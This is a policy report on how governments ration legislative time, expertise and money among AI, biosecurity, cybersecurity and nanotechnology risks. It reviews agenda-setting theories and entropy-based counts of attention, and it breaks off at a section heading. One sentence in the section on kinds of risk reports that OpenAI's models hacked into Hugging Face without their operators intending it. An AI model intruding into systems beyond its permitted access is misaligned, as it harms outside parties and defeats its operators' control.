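# How governments divide attention among several emerging technology risks

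## What government attention is and why it runs short

A government's attention to an issue is the legislative time, expert staff and money it spends on that issue. No government has enough of these for all its problems, so its agenda, the set of issues officials are seriously considering at a given time, leaves most problems out. Emerging technologies strain the agenda because several can pose risks in the same few years. *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (Kavanagh, 2019) lists AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, space technology and quantum computing among the fields advancing at once, in many cases faster than states could keep up with. When officials turn to one of these risks, do the others lose attention, or can they gain some too? And has competition from other risks helped or hurt the oversight of AI?

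In the autumn of 2026, Washington had to divide its limited attention among several technology risks. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI and had only a few working weeks left to pass any (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The signatories of an industry letter, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered in August, expected AI-run cyberattacks to become more frequent and complicated within months. In early December, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Former officials said in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that the White House's biosecurity team, once as many as 30 people, had shrunk until at times nobody there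 worked solely on biosecurity.

These problems needed different resources. The AI bills needed floor time in the House and Senate. The cryptography findings needed mathematicians and engineers at the security agencies, and then money to replace old software. Biosecurity needed people to fill vacant positions. Risks compete when they draw on the same resource, and a Senate vote on an AI bill takes none of a government cryptographer's time.

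### Legislative time

A bill in the US Congress has to get through a committee and then the full chamber, and different people ration the time at each stage. The committee's chair decides which subjects get a hearing and which bills get a markup, a session where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The majority party's leaders set the schedule for debates and votes in the full chamber.

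House leaders usually bring up a major bill under a "rule", a resolution that sets the length of debate and the permitted amendments. The House must adopt the rule by majority vote before it can debate the bill, so any faction large enough to deny the leaders that majority has leverage. The Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line Republicans, had this leverage over a year-end spending package in December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (2026). The leaders could get around the caucus by suspending the rules, but the bill would then need two-thirds of the votes.

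The Senate is slower. Most contested bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, and the procedure takes days. After the majority leader files the motion, a full day has to pass before the vote, and up to 30 hours of further debate can follow. A determined opponent can force the leader to do this twice, once to take up the bill and once to finish it, so a single disputed bill can fill most of a working week. A bill can pass at once by unanimous consent if no senator objects. Senator John Kennedy planned to try this in September 2026 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted his view that any other AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible".

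Congress has few weeks in which to legislate. Both chambers came back in mid-September 2026 for a brief session and then left to campaign until mid-November, as Shutt (2026) reported in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

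Much of the remaining time has an owner already. A must-pass bill is one that a legislature has to pass on schedule, such as a budget, and members often attach other measures to it. WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), a law firm's guide to the session after the election, set out what fell due:

- government funding, by December 11
- the annual defense authorization bill
- surface transportation programs, also by December 11
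- the Export-Import Bank's authorization, by December 31
- assorted healthcare and farm extensions

Nominations need only a simple majority, but they also use floor time. The firm's lawyers thought that if Republicans lost both chambers, a rush to confirm nominees could "crowd out legislation".

Senate leaders responded to the shortage by bundling bills. On December 3 the majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill, a placeholder whose text senators would fill in later. He said the defense bill could pass if it had "a legislative vehicle for it to ride on" (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Four days later he told the Senate that some of these bills could have moved individually earlier in the Congress, "but we are out of time" (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a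 Shutdown*). Thune was defending a disputed tactic, and House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, but the dates support his point about time. Bundling gets more laws out of each hour of debate, but it also lets a quarrel over one part, in this case money for the war with Iran, hold up everything else.

Congress could gain some time by sitting longer. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But canceling a recess would add only a few weeks, and the leaders who would have to cancel it also decide how the chamber uses that time.

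Other legislatures ration time for bills differently. In Britain, the government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so the main competition for a place is among ministers before a session begins. In the European Union, only the Commission can propose most laws. In all of these systems, somebody has to choose a small number of bills. That number is a large part of the legislature's agenda capacity, which is how many issues it can handle in a given period. Regulators and presidents can sometimes act without a new law, which relieves the pressure, but they then run into the next shortage.

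### Expertise

Governments take a long time to hire specialists and can lose them quickly. To judge whether an AI model could help design a pathogen, a government has to find one of the few people with the expertise, compete with private salaries, and often wait for a security clearance. Many specialists in central offices are also on temporary loan from other agencies. TIME reported that when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, the White House pandemic office was set to lose more than half of its 18 people within days, partly because several career staff were returning to their home agencies.

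Managers assign specialists to tasks, and beyond that the specialists decide how to use their limited time. No public calendar sets how this expertise is divided. By mid-2026 the pandemic office had one official and the National Security Council had a second biosecurity specialist. A former official quoted in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* expected the two to be "very selective" about what they took on. Such choices leave little trace, because a memo that no one had time to write has no number or sponsor on record, as an unpassed bill does.

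Expertise is also divided by field. A virologist cannot review a cipher, so a surge of work on cryptography does not directly take experts away from biosecurity. The overlap is greatest among generalists, such as senior White House aides and congressional committee staff, who handle whatever is urgent, and among the rare people who know two fields, such as AI and biology. If one technology risk takes expert attention from another, it is most likely to happen in these groups. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's own expertise.

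### Money

The US Congress is supposed to fund federal agencies each year through 12 appropriations bills. At the end of November 2026, neither chamber had finished them. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described the most likely substitute, a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running for a few weeks or months at existing funding levels. Last year's priorities therefore keep their money, and a risk that has grown since then gets nothing extra unless somebody negotiates an exception, known as an anomaly. For this round, the White House had asked for additions that included missile defense and wildfire suppression.

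Unlike the time available, a government's budget can grow. A legislature can borrow, raise taxes or pass a supplemental bill midyear. The Trump administration's defense request for fiscal 2027 came to $1.5 trillion, including $350 billion in supplemental funding outside the base budget. One budget expert gave the $1.15 trillion base request "zero" chance, but the obstacle was a lack of political will. An extra $50 million for testing AI models would be tiny beside these sums and need not come out of cybersecurity funding.

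The trade-off is much tighter within a single agency on a flat budget, because the money for a new program has to come from an old one. Using money also takes scarcer resources. Congress needs floor time to appropriate it, and an agency needs competent staff to spend it well. Hiring takes time, so a ministry that triples its budget for AI oversight in March will not have three times as many AI specialists by June.

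### Four kinds of risk and the offices that handle them

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, where familiar substances can take on new properties. The main worry has been that very small particles could harm workers, consumers or ecosystems in ways that tests on the bulk material would miss. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews these materials as chemicals, the Food and Drug Administration covers them in food, medicines and cosmetics, and workplace regulators handle exposure on the job.

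Biosecurity includes a wider range of dangers. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* covers Russian and North Korean weapons programs, small-scale crime, natural disease, laboratory accidents and pathogens that someone might design with AI. No single federal agency has ever been in charge of all of these. Health, agriculture, defense, homeland security and intelligence officials are each responsible for a part, which is why a coordinating staff at the White House matters so much.

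Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from intrusion and sabotage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, the National Security Agency protects the most sensitive government networks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards, including for cryptography. Private companies do much of the work, under what Kavanagh described as a mix of international law, political agreements, technical standards, national regulation and self-regulation.

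AI risks include misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and loss of control, in which a system does harm that its operators did not intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no one at OpenAI intended it. The Commerce Department set up an institute to test advanced models in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In Congress, several committees deal with AI. The Senate Banking Committee, whose remit includes export controls, questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about national security in December 2026.

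AI risks also compete with one another for attention. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' cognition and mental health, far fewer than on misinformation or discrimination. These are counts of research papers, and a ministry may divide its time quite differently. But overall attention to AI can rise a great deal while particular AI risks get almost none.

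### Displacement and linkage

An issue can lose attention because another gained it, which is called displacement. Linkage is the opposite effect, in which an issue gains attention because it is tied to another that already has it.

Displacement is hard to establish because a researcher has to estimate how much attention a risk would have received if the other risk had never come up. Suppose a committee holds 40 hearings a year, four of them on cybersecurity, and then decides to hold ten on AI. If the total stays at 40, ten other hearings have to go, but these may be on ports and broadband rather than on another technology risk. If the total rises to 50, cybersecurity's attention share, its part of all attention, falls from 10% to 8% even though it still has four hearings. And if cybersecurity does drop to two hearings, the cause may be a new chair or a year with few major cyberattacks.

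Biosecurity in 2026 is a fair example of linkage. As AI models became more capable in biology, OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risk, and officials began to take more interest in a field they had neglected. Must-pass bills can also produce linkage, since a modest AI provision that would never get Senate time on its own can pass as part of a defense bill.

An issue that gets attention through its link to another also depends on how the other fares. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for stronger biological safeguards, but the Trump administration later revoked the order, including those provisions. The link may also skew the work, since officials who come to biosecurity because of AI will probably think first of engineered pathogens and less of natural outbreaks or laboratory leaks. AI can take hearing time from biosecurity in Congress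 and at the same time raise biosecurity's standing in the White House.

### Yardsticks for oversight

Whether competition helps or hurts oversight depends on how one measures oversight. Laws passed are the easiest thing to count, but the count can mislead badly because it gives a weak law the same weight as a comprehensive safety law. In late September 2026, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the election dealt with consumers' electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

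The number of staff in post is a better guide to what a government can do from day to day, provided one counts people and not offices. The White House pandemic office formally existed again in July 2026, but it had one official, compared with the 18 people TIME had counted there in January 2025. Even a headcount is little guide to quality. A White House official dismissed the Biden administration's policy on screening orders for genetic material as inadequate, despite the staff who had worked on it. Spending can be compared from year to year, but when no single agency is responsible for a risk, analysts have to piece the figure together from many budgets, and reorganizations repeatedly interrupt the series.

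Oversight is meant to prevent harm, but prevented harm is almost impossible to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so a decade without an engineered pandemic may reflect good policy or luck. More attention also does not reliably produce better rules. For example, the Trump administration spent time on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens to understand them, and issued a new policy that some scientists found vague enough to impede legitimate work.

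Most research on the subject measures attention and laws because those leave records. Showing that one issue lost hearings to another is only the first step toward showing that anyone became less safe. This report begins with theories of agenda-setting, which predict when displacement and linkage should occur. It then turns to counts of hearings, speeches and laws, which test whether issues rise and fall together. Natural experiments come closer to showing cause because they use events, such as disasters, that push an issue up for reasons unrelated to competing issues. Survey and field experiments isolate how individual citizens and officials respond. The histories of nanotechnology, biosecurity and cybersecurity policy then cover whole cases over decades, followed by the record of AI up to December 2026 and a comparison of the institutions that have had to handle several risks together.

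## What theories of agenda-setting predict

Agenda-setting is how some problems come to receive serious attention from officials while others do not. Political scientists and sociologists developed the main theories between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly from American cases such as crime, health, transport and the environment. The theories were not designed for emerging technologies, so their predictions about several technology risks at once have to be inferred.

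### Scarce attention and crowded arenas

Most of these theories start from an idea in Herbert Simon's 1971 essay on designing organizations, which the blog post *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Most of the burden of a report therefore falls on its readers. If an agency sends a long threat assessment to 100 officials and each needs five hours to read it, reading it takes 500 hours of the government's time, whatever the report cost to write.

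Simon argued that a new office saves the rest of an organization attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An AI office that reads everything on AI and sends the president's aides one page a month leaves them more time for other risks, such as those involving pathogens or encryption, but daily warnings would leave them less. Governments often respond to a new risk by creating an office, which on Simon's argument could either free attention for other risks or take it away from them.

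The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described the same scarcity in public life in 1988. In their model, problems compete for places in "public arenas", such as newspapers, courts, foundations and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at a time. Newspapers have limited column space, and congressional committees can hold only so many hearings, as Maratea notes in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. Agenda capacity is the carrying capacity of a government institution. Audiences also have limits, including a finite supply of what Hilgartner and Bosk called "surplus compassion". *Junk News Bubbles* (2020) quotes that phrase to explain why its computer model of online attention has a fixed ceiling.

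In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, problems compete with one another, and so do rival ways of framing the same problem, as *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* explains in applying the model to health policy. A committee could hold ten hearings on AI and spend them all on jobs and children's safety, without discussing the risk of losing control of the technology.

Maratea lists several things that help a problem win a place on the agenda, including drama, novelty, support from powerful political and economic interests, a fit with wider cultural concerns, and a fit with the habits of the particular arena. Repetition counts against a problem, because audiences tire of the same warning. Hilgartner and Bosk argued that a problem's objective size does not decide whether people recognize it as a problem. That is probably too strong for governments, whose agencies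 count infections and intrusions and report when the numbers rise. But a cyberattack that closes a hospital is clearly more likely to get attention than the slow exposure of factory workers to nanoparticles, even if the two do equal harm.

Success in one arena also makes success in others more likely. Reporters cover a hearing, the coverage prompts a foundation to pay for research, and the research supplies witnesses for the next hearing. So attention to a risk can grow quickly across many arenas even though each has little room. Adding arenas does not remove the limit on attention, however. Maratea found that blogs made space for many more claims, but readers had no more time than before and concentrated on a few well-known sites. Similarly, a new congressional subcommittee on emerging technology would probably lead to more hearings without freeing any time on the Senate floor.

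### Why alarm fades

Anthony Downs, an economist, offered an explanation of why problems lose public attention before anyone has solved them. Downs's 1972 essay on environmental policy, much of which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces, divided the process into five stages:

1. The problem exists and may alarm some experts, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when people care.
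2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that a solution is near.
3. People learn that a solution would cost a great deal and that the arrangements behind the problem benefit somebody, often millions of people.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the institutions that governments created during the alarm almost always survive.

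The fourth stage involves only weak displacement, because interest in the older issue is already falling for other reasons when the newer one arrives. Attention to biosecurity could therefore drop during a surge of interest in AI without AI being the cause.

Linkage appears in the fifth stage, when, according to Downs, important parts of an old problem may become attached to another that later becomes prominent. Because of this linkage and the institutions that survive from earlier stages, a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. Downs's example of a surviving institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running antipoverty programs after poverty had faded as a national issue. Congress replaced the office with another agency within three years of his writing, so institutions can outlast public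 alarm but not indefinitely.

Downs thought problems were most likely to go through the cycle if they harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are not exciting enough in themselves to hold the public's attention. Most technology risks fit this description in ordinary years. Engineered pathogens, for example, have harmed few people, while the research that could produce one benefits many. Because a pandemic affects nearly everyone, attention to biosecurity should last longer after a pandemic than after a laboratory accident.

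Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his impression of one issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tracked when the US government created and changed federal organizations across policy areas. This activity also came in cycles, and it peaked with public concern or just after it. The timing fits Downs's claim that institutions created during a period of alarm remain after it fades. But not every problem starts the cycle. According to *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*, news coverage showed no such cycle after scientists identified Rice's whale as a separate and extremely endangered species. The same article cites researchers who think that broad topics such as climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely. The stages are best read as a common pattern with many exceptions.

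Downs wrote mainly about the public. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) describes psychologists' theories of finite pools of attention and worry, which are also mainly about the public. Government action becomes less likely when the public loses interest, but agency staff remain in place. Explaining how public concern leads to government action requires a theory of what officials do.

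### Windows for action

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in health and transport policy to learn how a subject gets onto the agenda and then to a decision. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon concluded that three processes, or "streams", run largely independently of one another and occasionally meet.

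In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. They may notice a worsening statistic, hear complaints about an existing program, or react to a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event such as an attack or accident. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft, criticize and revise proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The proposals that survive are technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the politicians whose votes they need. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in personnel, the national mood and pressure from organized groups.

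A policy window opens when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. These seldom coincide without help, and Kingdon gave a large role to "policy entrepreneurs", people who have spent years promoting a proposal and attach it to whatever problem is currently urgent. One of his cases was the health maintenance organization, a prepaid medical plan. Such plans had existed for decades, but by 1970 the cost of public health insurance was rising and the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician, presented prepaid plans to officials as the answer, and Congress passed a law to support them in 1973.

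Policy windows close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail to agree and turn to something else. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or a key supporter may leave office. Sometimes no proposal is ready, and drafting one takes longer than the window lasts. This last problem matters a great deal for technology risks, because a government that has employed no specialists on a subject in quiet years is unlikely to have a workable bill when an accident happens.

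Kingdon's account includes both displacement and linkage. Advocates of many causes try to use an open policy window, and there is rarely enough time or political support for all of them. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring program, so advocates can plan for them. The must-pass bills of December 2026 were predictable windows, and every AI or biosecurity provision that senators might have attached to them faced competition for space.

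Success on one subject can open a window for action on a similar one, which Kingdon called spillover. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, advocates of deregulating trucking could cite that precedent and draw on much of the same coalition, and they won their own law in 1980. This suggests that a law requiring outside tests of AI models might make it easier to pass a law on screening orders for synthetic DNA, provided that legislators see the two as similar. If they conclude that they have already dealt with technology, the first law could make them less willing to pass the second.

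### Specialists in parallel, leaders in sequence

Kingdon explained how one issue reaches a decision. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, asked why policy on most issues barely changes for years and then changes a great deal. They called their answer punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long stability broken by bursts of change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) reviews the theory and a decade of research on it.

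The theory rests on Simon's distinction between serial and parallel processing. A person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, which is serial processing. An organization can get around this limit by dividing the work. Governments divide it among policy subsystems, each made up of the committees, agencies, experts and interest groups that routinely handle one issue. With many subsystems, a government can deal with thousands of issues in parallel. For example, pesticide specialists can revise a safety limit while bank examiners revise a capital rule.

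The president and Congress as a whole cannot divide themselves in this way, so they take up major disputes one, or at most a few, at a time.

Policy within a subsystem tends to be stable. The members know one another, share an understanding of the issue and settle disputes by small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. Such a monopoly usually depends on a favorable public image of the policy. Civilian nuclear power had one while Americans associated it with economic progress and expertise. Opponents then drew attention to its dangers and environmental effects, outsiders felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse.

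Once an issue moves beyond its subsystem, a small change can lead to larger ones. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate this with crime in the late 1960s. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem all rose together, at a time of unrest in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Press coverage, hearings and public concern reinforced one another, so the researchers could not identify any one of them as the main cause. The three measures later stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to specialists, who now had a much larger budget.

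They also tested the theory on the federal budget as a whole, using yearly changes in 60 categories of spending from 1947 to 2003. If officials adjusted smoothly to many independent signals, the changes should have formed a bell curve. Instead, there were far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than in a bell curve, a shape that statisticians call leptokurtic. Friction can produce this shape. Suppose the pressure on a problem grows by three units a year and Congress acts only when it reaches ten. Congress does nothing for three years, then responds to all 12 units in the fourth.

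Other researchers found the same pattern in the budgets of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium, so it does not depend on American institutions. The pattern is weaker evidence about its cause, because wars and recessions also arrive in bursts, and even a perfectly attentive government would change its budgets abruptly if its problems changed abruptly. But researchers have also found that hearings and newspaper coverage change more smoothly than laws and budgets, which suggests that a good part of the abruptness arises between noticing a problem and acting on it.

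### Predictions for several risks at once

Together, these theories imply that displacement should be strongest at the top of government and weak inside subsystems. Suppose a president's senior staff can work seriously on eight issues and AI becomes the ninth. They have to drop one of the eight. If biosecurity is among them, it might be dropped, but so might any of the other seven. If biosecurity is not among them, AI's arrival still lowers its chance of filling the next vacancy, but a count of meetings or hearings would not show that loss.

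At lower levels of government, an AI debate in the Senate should have little effect on the chemists who review nanomaterials. But Baumgartner and colleagues expect subsystems to be well insulated only from their neighbors, and poorly insulated from above, since a president or Congress can impose a cut on many agencies at once. They therefore expect budget changes to be more extreme at the lower levels of government than at the top. A nanotechnology program could lose half its money without any of it going to AI. So a steep cut in a small program is not enough to establish displacement, and a researcher also has to find out who decided on the cut and where the money went.

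War and economic trouble may affect attention to technology risks more than competition among those risks does. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, argue that governments give priority to defense, international affairs, the economy, the rule of law and the running of government itself, and attend to other subjects when these leave room. On this view, a war should reduce attention to AI, biosecurity and nanotechnology together. Someone who looked only at those three would see attention to all of them fall and might conclude that they do not compete, when all three had lost attention to the war. The theory also implies that advocates have a reason to present a technology risk as a matter of national defense. This is easier for cybersecurity, where foreign governments carry out many of the attacks, than for the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen.

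Officials and advocates will probably link two risks that share a cause, an agency or a remedy. A shared cause lets officials explain both risks together, as when a more capable AI model makes it easier to launch cyberattacks and to make biological weapons. A shared remedy gives two groups of advocates a reason to work together, because a single bill or budget line can serve both. Sociologists have studied such links less than they might have. Joel Best, who studies how people construct social problems, noted the weakness of case studies that treat a problem as if it had no ties to other claims.

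When one agency handles two risks, attention to one could increase or reduce attention to the other. News about one risk can easily lead managers to think about the other. But the two risks share a budget and staff, so every specialist moved to AI may be taken from other work. The theories of Kingdon and Downs point toward linkage, while Simon's points toward displacement. The most likely outcome is that the agency's leaders start to talk about both risks while staff hours shift toward the more prominent one, unless the legislature gives the agency more money.

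A new risk without its own subsystem should lose attention most easily. No committee must hold an annual hearing on it, no office submits a budget request for it, and no established group complains if its funding is cut. Its attention comes almost entirely from leaders and the press, who can withdraw it in a week. This is compatible with Downs's cycle, because a new risk may well draw more attention than an established one at the moment of alarm and still keep less of it afterward.

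The members of a policy subsystem who keep attention on an issue when public interest is low may be the ones who like current policy. A policy monopoly dominated by industry, for example, can give a risk steady attention while resisting every serious reform. Governments are more likely to neglect a risk that has no subsystem, but they can also rebuild policy on it from scratch more easily.

### Where the theories are weak

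All of these accounts explain past shifts better than they forecast new ones. Baumgartner and colleagues expect some policy to be changing suddenly at almost any time, but acknowledge that they cannot say which policy or when. Kingdon's claim that laws pass when a policy window is open explains nothing if the only sign of an open window is that a law passed. An analyst can avoid this circularity by naming the signs in advance, such as a recent focusing event, a drafted bill and a sympathetic committee chair, and then counting how often periods with those signs produce a law.

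The term "subsystem" is also loose enough to fit any outcome. Whenever a risk lost attention, a defender of the theory could say that its subsystem must have been weak. Researchers can test the prediction about new risks only if they measure the subsystem's strength beforehand, by its permanent staff, its budget line and the committee responsible for it.

Jennings and colleagues instead criticize earlier scholars for studying issues one at a time and so saying little about how attention to one affects the rest. This is somewhat unfair to Downs, whose fourth stage includes a rival issue, and to Kingdon, who discussed spillover, but it is right about the methods. A case history of environmental policy cannot show which issues dropped off the agenda when the environment was added. That takes data on many issues over the same period, which researchers have since used to measure how widely a government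 spreads its attention.

Attention also does not guarantee action. Baumgartner and colleagues treat a place on the high-level agenda as a precondition for major change, but they add that opponents often weaken reform at the point of decision. After a hearing, a working rule still requires a vote, an appropriation and hiring, and it often faces a lawsuit. Hearings on a risk could therefore double without producing any action, or fall by half without reducing safety if the main law had already passed and its staff stayed in place.

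### Observations that would test the predictions

The predictions are specific enough to test. The table lists the evidence that would support or contradict each one, assuming that researchers have accounted for changes in the severity of the risks.

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement is strongest at the top of government | A surge in one risk cuts leaders' speeches, floor time or senior meetings on others, while specialist agencies keep their staff and workload | Leaders add the new risk without dropping anything, or specialist agencies lose as much as leaders' agendas do |
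| War and economic trouble squeeze several technology risks together | AI, biosecurity and nanotechnology all lose leaders' attention when a war or recession begins | Technology risks hold steady in a crisis and fall mainly when another technology rises |
| Linkage appears where risks share a cause, an agency or a remedy | Attention to a related risk rises soon after the first, and officials cite the connection in bills, budgets or job descriptions | Related risks gain no more than unrelated ones, or rise together only because one event affected both |
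| A shared agency brings linkage in talk and displacement in staff time | Agency leaders mention both risks more often while specialists move from one to the other on a flat budget | Staff and money for both risks grow together without new funds, or the agency's leaders drop one risk altogether |
| A new risk without its own subsystem is the most exposed | After the alarm passes, its attention falls further than that of risks with permanent staff, a budget line and a responsible committee | It keeps its attention for years without such institutions, or established risks fall just as far |

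## What counts of hearings, speeches and laws show

Researchers can count how often each issue appears in government records of hearings, speeches and laws. These counts can cover many issues over several decades, so researchers can use them to test whether attention to one issue tends to fall when attention to another rises. But someone first has to decide what each hearing, speech or law was about.

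### Sorting records by topic

The largest effort of this kind is the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of research teams that sort government records from many countries into a common list of topics. It grew out of a project that Baumgartner and Jones started in the United States in the 1990s. For a congressional hearing or a law, a coder usually reads a summary and picks the one topic that fits best. For a speech, coders divide the text into policy statements, each about a sentence long, and give each statement a topic. A president who promises to cut taxes and rebuild the navy has made two statements, one on the economy and one on defense.

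The version that Jennings and colleagues used has 19 major topics, such as health, agriculture, defense and international affairs, but none for AI, cybersecurity or biosecurity. One topic covers space, science, technology and communications, so a statement on AI laboratories could fall into the same category as one on weather satellites.

Coders also make mistakes. In the speeches that Jennings and colleagues studied, the coders were on average 80% reliable at dividing the text into statements and 85% reliable at choosing the topic. Errors of that size matter much more for a technology that gets two statements in a speech than for the economy, which may get 50.

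### Measuring how widely attention is spread

Once the records are coded, each topic's attention share is easy to calculate. To describe the whole agenda with one number, Jennings and colleagues used entropy, a measure from information theory:

H = −Σ p ln p

In this formula, p is a topic's share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all topics. A topic that gets no attention contributes zero. H ranges from 0, when one topic gets all the attention, to the logarithm of the number of topics, when all have equal shares. For 19 topics, that maximum is 2.94. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power H converts the score into an equivalent number of equal topics. A score of 2.1 means that attention is about as spread out as it would be over eight equal topics.

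Suppose a legislature at first holds 10 days of hearings a year on each of four risks: AI, cybersecurity, biosecurity and nanotechnology. The table shows two ways AI could come to dominate the hearings.

| | Days on AI | Days on each other risk | Total days | Share of each other risk | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25% | 1.39 |
| The legislature adds days for AI | 70 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
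| The legislature moves days to AI | 28 | 4 | 40 | 10% | 0.94 |

Whether the legislature adds days for AI or moves them from the other three risks, AI ends up with 70% of the days and each of the others with 10%. The entropy is therefore the same in both cases, H = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. When the legislature adds days, the other risks lose none. When it moves days, each of them loses six out of every ten, and only this change is displacement. A researcher needs the number of days as well as the shares to distinguish the two.

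Even the extra days may take time from work that a count of hearings misses. If the committee hires nobody to help prepare 60 more days of hearings, its staff will have less time for everything else.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which topic has which share. Jennings and colleagues give the example of an agenda with seven topics, on which one has 50% of the attention, another has 25% and the rest have 5% each. If the top two trade places, the entropy stays at 1.44. AI could therefore take over cybersecurity's share of an agenda without changing the entropy.

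### Leaders' speeches in six countries

Jennings and colleagues applied this measure to about 50,000 statements from the annual speeches in which the governments of Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States set out their plans. These include the State of the Union address and the British monarch's speech. Most of the series begin in the 1940s or 1950s, and all end between 2005 and 2008. Speeches suit a study of displacement better than most records because their length is limited, so a new subject usually has to replace another.

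On average, attention was most spread out in the Netherlands, with an entropy of 2.44, and least spread out in France, with 1.80. The American average was 2.12, but individual American speeches ranged from 1.21, equivalent to an even split among about three topics, to 2.67, equivalent to an even split among about 14.

The researchers then estimated how a speech's entropy changed as one topic took a larger share. They allowed for the previous year's entropy, the number of statements, the party in power and lasting differences between countries. The table gives the estimated change in H for a 10-percentage-point rise in a topic's share.

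| Topic | Change in H |
|---|---|
| International affairs | −0.10 |
| The economy | −0.06 |
| Defense | −0.05 |
| Government operations | −0.05 |
| Law and crime | +0.05 (weak evidence) |
| Education | +0.16 |
| Transportation | +0.35 |
| Space, science, technology and communications | +0.39 |

When leaders talked more about foreign affairs, defense, the economy or the running of government, they covered a narrower range of subjects. A 20-point increase for international affairs would take the average American speech from the equivalent of about eight equally covered topics to fewer than seven. Left-wing and right-wing governments did not differ much once the researchers accounted for the topics each favored.

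These narrow agendas did not last. Only about a third of a departure from a country's usual entropy carried over into the next year's speech, so most of a shock's effect was gone within two years. The old subjects did not necessarily come back. A leader who dropped the environment during a war could afterward return to a broad agenda that included housing instead.

Jennings and colleagues take this as strong support for their theory that the core functions of government come first. Technology is among the issues that leaders can put off, and it came up so rarely that many speeches did not mention it.

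Part of this result is arithmetic, though. Entropy tends to fall when a large topic grows and to rise when a small one does, whatever the topics are. A speech with 90% on defense and 10% on technology has an entropy of 0.33, while one with 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.50. The economy and foreign affairs are usually large topics in these speeches and technology is tiny, so one would expect the signs in the table even if the core functions were not special. The researchers reply that above-average attention alone does not explain the effect, but a regression on entropy is a weak test of that claim. A more direct test would estimate how many statements on technology disappear for each extra statement on defense.

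For the same reason, the study's claim that core issues do not compete is not convincing. Leaders could replace statements on the economy with statements on defense and leave the entropy unchanged. The study does support the prediction that wars and economic trouble narrow the range of topics leaders talk about. It is much weaker evidence that these events displace any particular technology risk, and the speeches predate serious political interest in AI.

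### Terrorism and the agencies that handle other risks

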